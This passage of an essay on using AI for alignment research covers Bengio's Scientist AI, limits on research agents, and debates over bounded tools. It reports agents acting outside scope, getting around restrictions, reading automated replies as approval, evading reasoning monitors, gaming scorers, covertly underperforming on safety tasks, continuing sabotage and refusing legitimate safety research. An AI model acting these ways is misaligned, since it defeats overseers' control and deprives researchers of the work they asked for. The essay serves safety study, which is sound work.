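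If a script runs every suggested experiment without human approval, the cycle of experiments becomes a loop of this kind, at level 2 on the autonomy scale. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the AI might suggest tampering with the source of the data to gain more information, and they would exclude this from the experiments it can propose.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop these ideas. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero started with $30 million and over a dozen researchers. The plan was to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a system as large as the leading models. Bengio says a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a small demonstration wouldn't protect people from the most capable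 agents.

In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) quoted Bengio as very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. The mathematical case followed in July, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The most important is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Their main result has the form:

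$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the data equally well. $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper argues, without measurements from a real system, that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training pushes towards them.

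The paper gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for turning ordinary text into statements that separate claims from facts. Its result also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse by people, or agents that use the predictor as a component. Honest mistakes are a large omission for alignment research, since Bowkis and colleagues worry about agents that aren't scheming but still lead everyone to a wrong safety assessment.

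In late 2026, CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* still described LawZero as an organisation that "strives to develop" trustworthy AI. LawZero's case for the Scientist AI therefore rests on theory, and no one yet knows how well such a system would do research.

### Which alignment work each design could cover

The entries in this table are estimates, because nobody has compared the four designs on the same alignment tasks.

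| Design | Work it could cover | Work it suits badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering a text predictor | Criticising arguments, proposing concepts, inventing test scenarios | Anything that needs thousands of outputs |
| Asking for future papers | Drafts of proofs, theories and research plans that people can check | Safety assessments, where a subtle falsehood could go unnoticed |
| Splitting a question | Labelling features, grading transcripts, checking a long proof | Finding new concepts, weighing connected evidence |
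| Scientist AI | Choosing experiments for interpretability and audits, estimating risks, checking an agent's actions | Deciding which questions matter |

A working Scientist AI could also help with an overall safety assessment. It could consider the theory that several tests share a flaw and work out how that would affect the estimated risk, but people would still have to judge whether the probability it gave that theory was reasonable.

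The search for training methods is the hardest kind of research to fit into any of these designs, because speed is the main reason to use agents for it. To get that speed, a team has to let the AI choose the next step, and can then only limit how far each run may go.

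## Setting limits on a research agent

A team that lets an agent choose its own steps still decides how long it runs, what it can reach, who scores its work, when a person looks, how many agents work together and when they stop. Suppose the team wants a training method that makes a model flatter its users less. These settings are a reasonable start, though nobody has tested them as a set:

| Choice | Setting for the flattery project |
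| --- | --- |
| Length of run | Eight hours, after which the agent can continue from its notes |
| Access | Its own machine, with copies of papers and code libraries but no internet |
| Scorer | People write it and a separate program runs it. They keep a second test that the agent never sees |
| Human checks | After every run, and before anything leaves the machine |
| Number of agents | One, or several that work separately |
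| Stopping | After six runs, or at once if the agent tries to exceed its permissions |

### Length of run

Long runs can produce results that short ones can't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and that disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture. In limited internal use, the model also took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

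A short time limit can stop an agent before it produces any result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to take over a simulated company network, which required them to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. A 12-hour limit would have stopped at least half of either model's runs before they succeeded. Some alignment work needs less time. On average, Chen and colleagues' agents beat the best human proposal within a working day.

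Short runs also protect less than one might expect. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful in any given hour, the risk over 40 hours is:

$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 4\%$$

Five eight-hour runs carry the same 4% risk in total. Splitting the work helps only if someone checks between runs, or if the hourly risk rises as a run goes on. It may well rise, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, though training improved this. But in one of OpenAI's cases, the model got past a restriction in about an hour, so an eight-hour limit would not have prevented it.

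### Access to the network and other systems

During tests in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against real people or systems outside their tasks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. After the incidents, AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluations only around the start of October, with tighter access and live monitoring. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls, and held back one large run until 28 August.

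Cutting off the agent's internet access from the start would hinder the flattery project much less. The agent needs papers, code libraries and a model to train, and the team can supply copies of all three, though the agent wouldn't have the newest papers. A project that studies how models behave on live websites would lose far more, and its team might have to build a simulated web instead.

Permissions inside the organisation matter too. In a later test of OpenAI's long-running model, some processes on a machine had hung, and the model tried to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it did anything, but on a machine shared with other projects, it could have destroyed colleagues' work.

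Written instructions are a poor substitute for a technical block. In an AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others. OpenAI had found the opposite ranking in its own test, where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI built that test from one of the summer incidents, so a model could pass it and still overstep in a different situation. Astra may also have recognised AISI's simulation and behaved differently, so neither result is a good reason to rely on a model's restraint alone.

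### Who writes and holds the scorer

When agents cheat on a test, even specialists may be unable to say what the score means. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June than by any other public model that it had evaluated with the same basic software. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The answer depends on how METR counts the cheating:

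| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding runs in which the agent cheated removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Other groups have found the same problem. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and agents gamed their scores in both of Anthropic's studies of automated alignment research.

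A team can keep the scorer where the agent can't change it, but then the agent can't fix the scorer's mistakes. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a model is responsible for a project's tests and one test wrongly fails correct code. A teammate switches the test off and asks the model to approve. A Claude Opus model approved three times, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. Following those instructions would have blocked correct code. The model refused every time when switching off a check could harm someone. It is safer to let the agent report a suspected error and have a person correct the scorer.

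The main drawback of a separate scorer is the human time it takes, since people have to write it before the search begins. A second, hidden test adds to this work but doesn't slow the agent down, because the team needs to run it only on the few methods that do best on the first.

### When a person looks

Many safety controls require a person to approve sensitive actions one at a time. OpenAI found that this isn't enough for long runs, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI added a monitoring system that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

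OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. Because these were known kinds of failure, the test gives little evidence about how well the safeguards would catch new ones. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since had to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

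A checkpoint only works if a person is there to respond. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request that no person has answered should therefore count as refused. This rule can waste a night of computing if the agent asks at midnight, so the team should reserve such requests for actions that are hard to undo, and let the agent do other work while it waits.

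People should also check what the agent did rather than rely on its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor a system's reasoning are weakening. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning when told to, although it broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

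### How many agents work together

Several agents can search faster than one, but a group of well-behaved agents may behave worse than any of its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. The agents advised a business in ten tasks and wrote software in two. Each task set a business goal against ethical behaviour, which in the advice tasks meant following the principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics.

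In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers and proposed a financial health programme instead. Its proposal scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinance automatically, which scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Single agents refused more often than teams, but refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap in the business tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

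Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how the teams divided the work. An agent asked only for a financial forecast had no reason to think about the borrowers. When an agent raised concerns, others ignored its emails or left it off later ones. In the software tasks, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without looking further.

The gap depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores on the business tasks fell from 0.48 to about 0.05, but on a task about recommending news articles it stayed at 0.14. GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, partly because its single agents already scored low. Changing the team's structure made little difference across 90 versions. None of the tasks was alignment research, but a team of research agents could lose a constraint in the same way. If the manager is told that benchmark data is off limits but the agent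 that collects training examples isn't, the rule has no effect on what that agent collects.

The team can write every such rule into every subtask. It can also run agents separately and compare their reports, as Anthropic did with its auditing agents. Separate agents duplicate some work, but they can't persuade each other to drop a concern.

### When to stop

An agent that decides when to stop can stop too early or too late. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up with much of their budget unused, while one of Chen and colleagues' searches continued for days after finding its best result. The program that runs the agent should enforce the upper limit, and a person should be able to restart a search that ends too early.

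A simple calculation helps set that limit. Suppose an agent learns nothing from its results, so every attempt is equally likely to be the best. After 100 attempts, there is a 50% chance that another 100 will produce a new best, because the best of all 200 is as likely to be in the first half as in the second. An agent that does learn should have a better chance than this. If the best score hasn't moved for several doublings of the number of attempts, continuing the same search is probably a waste of money. Stopping early risks missing a late breakthrough, but the team can reduce that risk by starting a new run with a different idea.

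### Refusals and withheld effort

All these limits assume that the agent is trying to do the work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by having four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. The models objected, for example, to research that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or said that an AI shouldn't help to train itself without proper human oversight. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

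By April 2026, refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest Claude models that AISI tested. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios and again reports no case of a model starting sabotage on its own. The paper of the same name, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, adds that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. The researchers also gave models a half-finished project in which sabotage of the research had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none, which matters when one agent takes over another's notes. All the models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in a real laboratory.

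In late 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on matched tasks described as capabilities work, a problem that is harder to spot than a refusal. thezvi quotes the findings in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where Astra's reasoning contained a decision to hold back. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests.

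Nobody has shown that Astra was trying to undermine safety research. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, thinks the model more likely treats such tasks as suspect but avoids refusing openly. Many of the tasks involve jailbreaks or evading monitors, which resemble behavior the model was trained to avoid. The research suffers either way. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it would probably be unable to catch the model covertly trying to underperform.

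An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. A team that fills its prompts with general warnings may get less work from the agent, which is another reason to enforce limits through permissions. To detect withheld effort, the team can give the same task to a model from another developer, or give the agent a version that doesn't mention safety, and compare the results. This takes a lot of data. If the success rates are 10% and 16%, the team needs about 250 independent grading criteria in each version for the gap to reach two standard errors. OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem when a project that had been stuck for days with Astra moved quickly after they switched models.

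### Problems that bounded tools share

Going back to a bounded tool removes most of these choices, but the tool can still give a poor answer. One of the refusals Souly and colleagues encountered in their own work came in an ordinary chat, when a researcher asked for help formatting some text.

Flattery is a problem in single answers too. Anthropic reported in 2023 that AI assistants often give inaccurate answers that appeal to the user, and that training on human feedback contributes to this. AISI found in 2026 that the wording of a request affects how much a model flatters. For example, a model may simply agree with a researcher who writes "I'm confident this test catches deception", but may give a useful list of gaps if asked what the test could miss. A bounded tool can also make errors that reviewers don't notice, and time limits and network blocks don't prevent them.

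## Are the most urgent parts the ones bounded tools can do safely?

Alignment researchers disagree about which work is most urgent, and the usefulness of bounded tools depends largely on who is right. If the main need is better tests and training methods, researchers can make substantial progress without giving an AI much autonomy. But if the field still lacks its central ideas, these tools may mostly speed up the wrong work.

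### Automating experiments first

Carlsmith would start with empirical work, where experiments expose mistakes, and he expects companies to put a lot of effort into automating similar work in other sciences.

His first goal is an AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers, which he calls an alignment MVP, after the business term "minimum viable product". An aligned superintelligence would also fit this description, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than one. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have much faster help with the remaining work. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people would then stop checking the work.

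An alignment MVP also has to do conceptual research, which people are worse at judging. Carlsmith suggests using automated experiments to find out which ways of checking such research work:

- Leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce those results, with the help of an oversight method such as debate.
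- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI help lets them spot the mistakes.
- Train a model on easy problems and test it on medium ones. How well the training carries over is evidence about hard problems that nobody can grade.

Most of this testing needs little autonomy because someone can score the result of each experiment. A person could design the string theory experiment and have a script repeat it with dozens of oversight methods. Carlsmith adds that AIs used for alignment research may not need long-term goals or much knowledge of their own situation. Each AI can do a short task even though the field has a long-term aim.

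The results may not carry over to alignment. An oversight method that helps physicists judge string theory could fail on a safety argument. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a scheming model could behave well on the easy and medium problems and then sabotage the hard ones. Another worry is that if developers retrain a model until a test stops finding a fault, they might only teach the model to hide it. He answers that training on a test is very different from using it only as a check.

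### The problem Soares thinks most plans miss

Soares expects an AI's abilities to spread suddenly into many new fields at some point, without its good behaviour doing the same. He calls this the sharp left turn. He compares it to human evolution, which favoured people who had more surviving children but produced humans clever enough to invent birth control. He thinks nobody knows how to keep an AI pursuing even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, through such a change.

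He reviews other researchers' plans in imagined dialogues and warns that he may be misrepresenting their views. He supports interpretability research but thinks it would solve this problem only under three conditions, all of which he doubts would hold. The tools would have to keep working on the more capable AI's difficult concepts, the AI's design would have to let people aim it at a chosen concept, and people would have to understand it well enough to do so.

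The plan closest to relying on bounded tools is Eric Drexler's proposal to split AI into separate services, each doing one part of a job. Soares expects that the services will either be too weak to matter or that one of them will contain a general AI, and with it the whole alignment problem. He also expects somebody else's general AI to end the world before people with narrow services can prevent it. Like Yudkowsky's objection to weak AIs, these objections are much weaker when narrow services are used only for parts of a research programme.

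### Research that takes years of unbroken thought

Soares gives another reason why more labour may not help. In his toy model, aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in projects that last five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each and can't be solved any faster.

If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the work that can be divided among researchers. Bounded tools would mostly speed up that work, which wouldn't cause the delay because 180 people could finish it in five years. Soares thinks studying an existing AI's behaviour and internals is the easiest work to divide, while developing a theory of minds and goals takes the most unbroken thought.

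The 25 years are only an illustration. Soares bases the general point on cases such as Einstein's general relativity, and on fields that needed a new generation of researchers to replace a bad framework. AI companies release new models far more often than once a generation, but a new model learns from the existing literature, so it may pick up the same bad framework.

An AI that thinks faster than people could shorten this kind of work too. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster. At 30 times human speed, a 25-year problem would take ten months. But the AI would have to stay with one line of thought for the equivalent of 25 years, which is the opposite of how a bounded tool works. Soares also thinks this kind of research is the most likely to give an AI goals of its own.

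### Should researchers speed up the skills that safety work needs?

The Redwood Research post, by Greenblatt and Stastny, is mainly about a company that is running out of time and lets AIs take over almost all the work of aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. They think this would be hugely risky and that gaining more time would be much better. If a company has to do it, they would want it to use AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

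Such an AI might still lack an important skill. For example, AIs might become good enough at programming and experiments two years before they become good enough at judging messy arguments. By then, they may also be far better at other things, including deceiving people. Redwood Research would therefore try to speed up progress on skills that companies may neglect, such as conceptual research and sound judgement where feedback is poor.

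A critic replied in 2026 that the same weaknesses hold back AI development in general. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a prompting trick and led to reasoning models with much broader abilities. If work on conceptual skills has a similar effect, everyone will have less time for slower projects, such as arguing for a pause.

The critic also expects trustworthiness to be a tighter limit than skill. An AI may be excellent at alignment research and still flatter or deceive the people who use it. Conceptual skill will probably improve as models become more capable, so the critic would rather work on alignment directly, for instance by making models less likely to recognise tests. The critic is unsure about this, and would reconsider if someone found a method that improves one narrow skill but not others.

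Cooper and colleagues found that extra written reasoning, which helps models a lot with maths and code, did little for their judgement of conceptual arguments. This is some evidence that conceptual skill may lag behind general progress, but it doesn't show that people can improve conceptual skill without speeding up everything else. Redwood Research accepts that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

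The two sides are partly discussing different situations when they disagree about trust, because Greenblatt and Stastny assume that somebody has dealt with scheming separately. Trust also matters less when the AI is a bounded tool whose objections a researcher can judge directly. Better conceptual skill would therefore help people immediately, even if they never hand the work over to AI. But a developer can put the same improved model into an agent the next day.

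### How much faster can research get?

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. People spend eight of them on code and experiments, and two on choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the first part 20 times faster, it takes 0.4 weeks, but the project still takes 2.4 weeks in all. The whole project is faster by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/20} = \frac{1}{0.24} \approx 4.2$$

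Even if the AI's part took no time at all, people would still need their two weeks, so the project could never go more than five times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The numbers are invented, but they help to compare different improvements:

| Change | Length of project | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI does its part 20 times faster | 2.4 weeks | 4.2 times |
| AI does its part 500 times faster | 2.0 weeks | 5.0 times |
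| AI does its part 20 times faster, and a bounded tool halves the time people need | 1.4 weeks | 7.1 times |
| AI does its part 20 times faster, but people need twice as long to judge the results | 4.4 weeks | 2.3 times |

Once AI does its part 20 times faster, a tool that helps people judge results more quickly helps more than a much faster agent. Such a tool might list the assumptions behind a result or point to the ten transcripts most worth reading. The last row is a real possibility because agents can produce more research than people have time to check.

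In the same calculation, people's judgement took 20% of the original project but takes 83% of the faster one, so a company that wants more speed will be tempted to automate judgement next, which is the work people find hardest to check. Bowkis and colleagues expect something like this shift at a later stage, when people's role would resemble that of a funding body evaluating a grant's results.

Redwood Research uses Amdahl's law to argue against waiting for a more capable AI. A company might need a few months to make the handover safe whichever AI it uses, so an AI that works 500 times faster than people would save little time over one that works 20 times faster. Suppose the preparation takes three months and the remaining work would take people 20 months. The whole job would take four months with the slower AI and just over three with the faster one.

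But if the remaining work would take people 25 years, the totals are 18 months and less than four months. The argument therefore depends on how much research is left, and Soares and the others disagree about that. Greenblatt and Stastny answer that the first AIs could decide whether to hand over to more capable ones, and that at the speed they think, they would have plenty of time to consider it.

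### Where urgent work and bounded tools overlap

This table compares the evidence on each kind of work with researchers' views of what matters. "None" means no AI has clearly done the work well at any level of autonomy.

| Work | Lowest level with good results | How people check it | Who gives it priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling features inside a model | 1 | See whether the label predicts activations on new text | Carlsmith, as part of making models easier to understand |
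| Writing and running tests | 1 for single questions, 2 for conversations | Read a sample of transcripts | Carlsmith |
| Auditing for hidden goals | 2, with a human reviewer | Look for evidence in transcripts and training data | Carlsmith and Redwood Research, because of scheming |
| Training out a known fault | 2 | Use benchmarks that the AI can't see | Carlsmith and Chen and colleagues |
| Proving a fixed theorem | 2 | Run a proof checker | Nobody by itself; Soares values the theory behind it |
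| Criticising an argument | 0 | Weigh each objection | Redwood Research, as part of conceptual skill |
| Choosing what a test should measure | None | Run follow-up experiments, which find some mistakes | Bowkis and colleagues |
| Finding new central concepts | None | Test any predictions; otherwise argue about them | Soares |
| Judging overall safety | None | No reliable method | Bowkis and colleagues |

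What Carlsmith calls empirical research best combines urgency with a limited need for autonomy. Bounded tools can do much of it, and most of the rest needs only short agent runs with a set question and budget. Agents running whole projects have found better training methods than people did, but mainly because they could try so many methods.

Chen and colleagues chose to work on known faults partly because such work is comparatively safe to automate, since people have already described each fault and built benchmarks for it. The most dangerous fault may be one that nobody has described, and a search for better training methods can't target it until somebody does.

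The last three rows are different, because what they lack is a reliable way to judge the result rather than more autonomy.

The rows also depend on one another. A search for training methods is only as useful as the score it optimizes, so each hour people spend choosing a better score can make thousands of hours of automated work more useful.

### If alignment is easy, and if it is very hard

If methods like today's are nearly enough, the urgent work is to find faults, fix them and check that the fixes hold on new models. Short runs and fixed pipelines can do most of this. Companies may still use longer-running agents to save time, but safety wouldn't depend on them.

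In the middle case, which is closest to Carlsmith's view, this work is necessary but not enough. Bounded tools and closely limited agents could do most of the first stage, including experiments on how to check conceptual work. If those experiments succeed, people will be better able to decide how much of the next stage to hand over. If they fail, people will at least know that they can't yet trust an AI's conceptual research. Carlsmith stresses that the plan also needs enough time, computing power and staff, and that slowing AI development remains extremely important even if the automation works.

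If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, the urgent work is the kind of theory bounded tools help with least, and an agent able to produce it may be too dangerous to use. Gaining time would then be most useful. Carlsmith's alternatives include a long global pause and whole brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer so that human researchers could think faster.

Even in this case, an important use of bounded tools is to produce evidence of danger that might persuade governments and companies to slow down. This is much easier than producing evidence of safety. A single confirmed case of a model sabotaging real work shows that it can happen, and a person can check that case in an afternoon. To show that the model is safe, people would have to infer from thousands of harmless transcripts how it would behave in situations nobody has tested.
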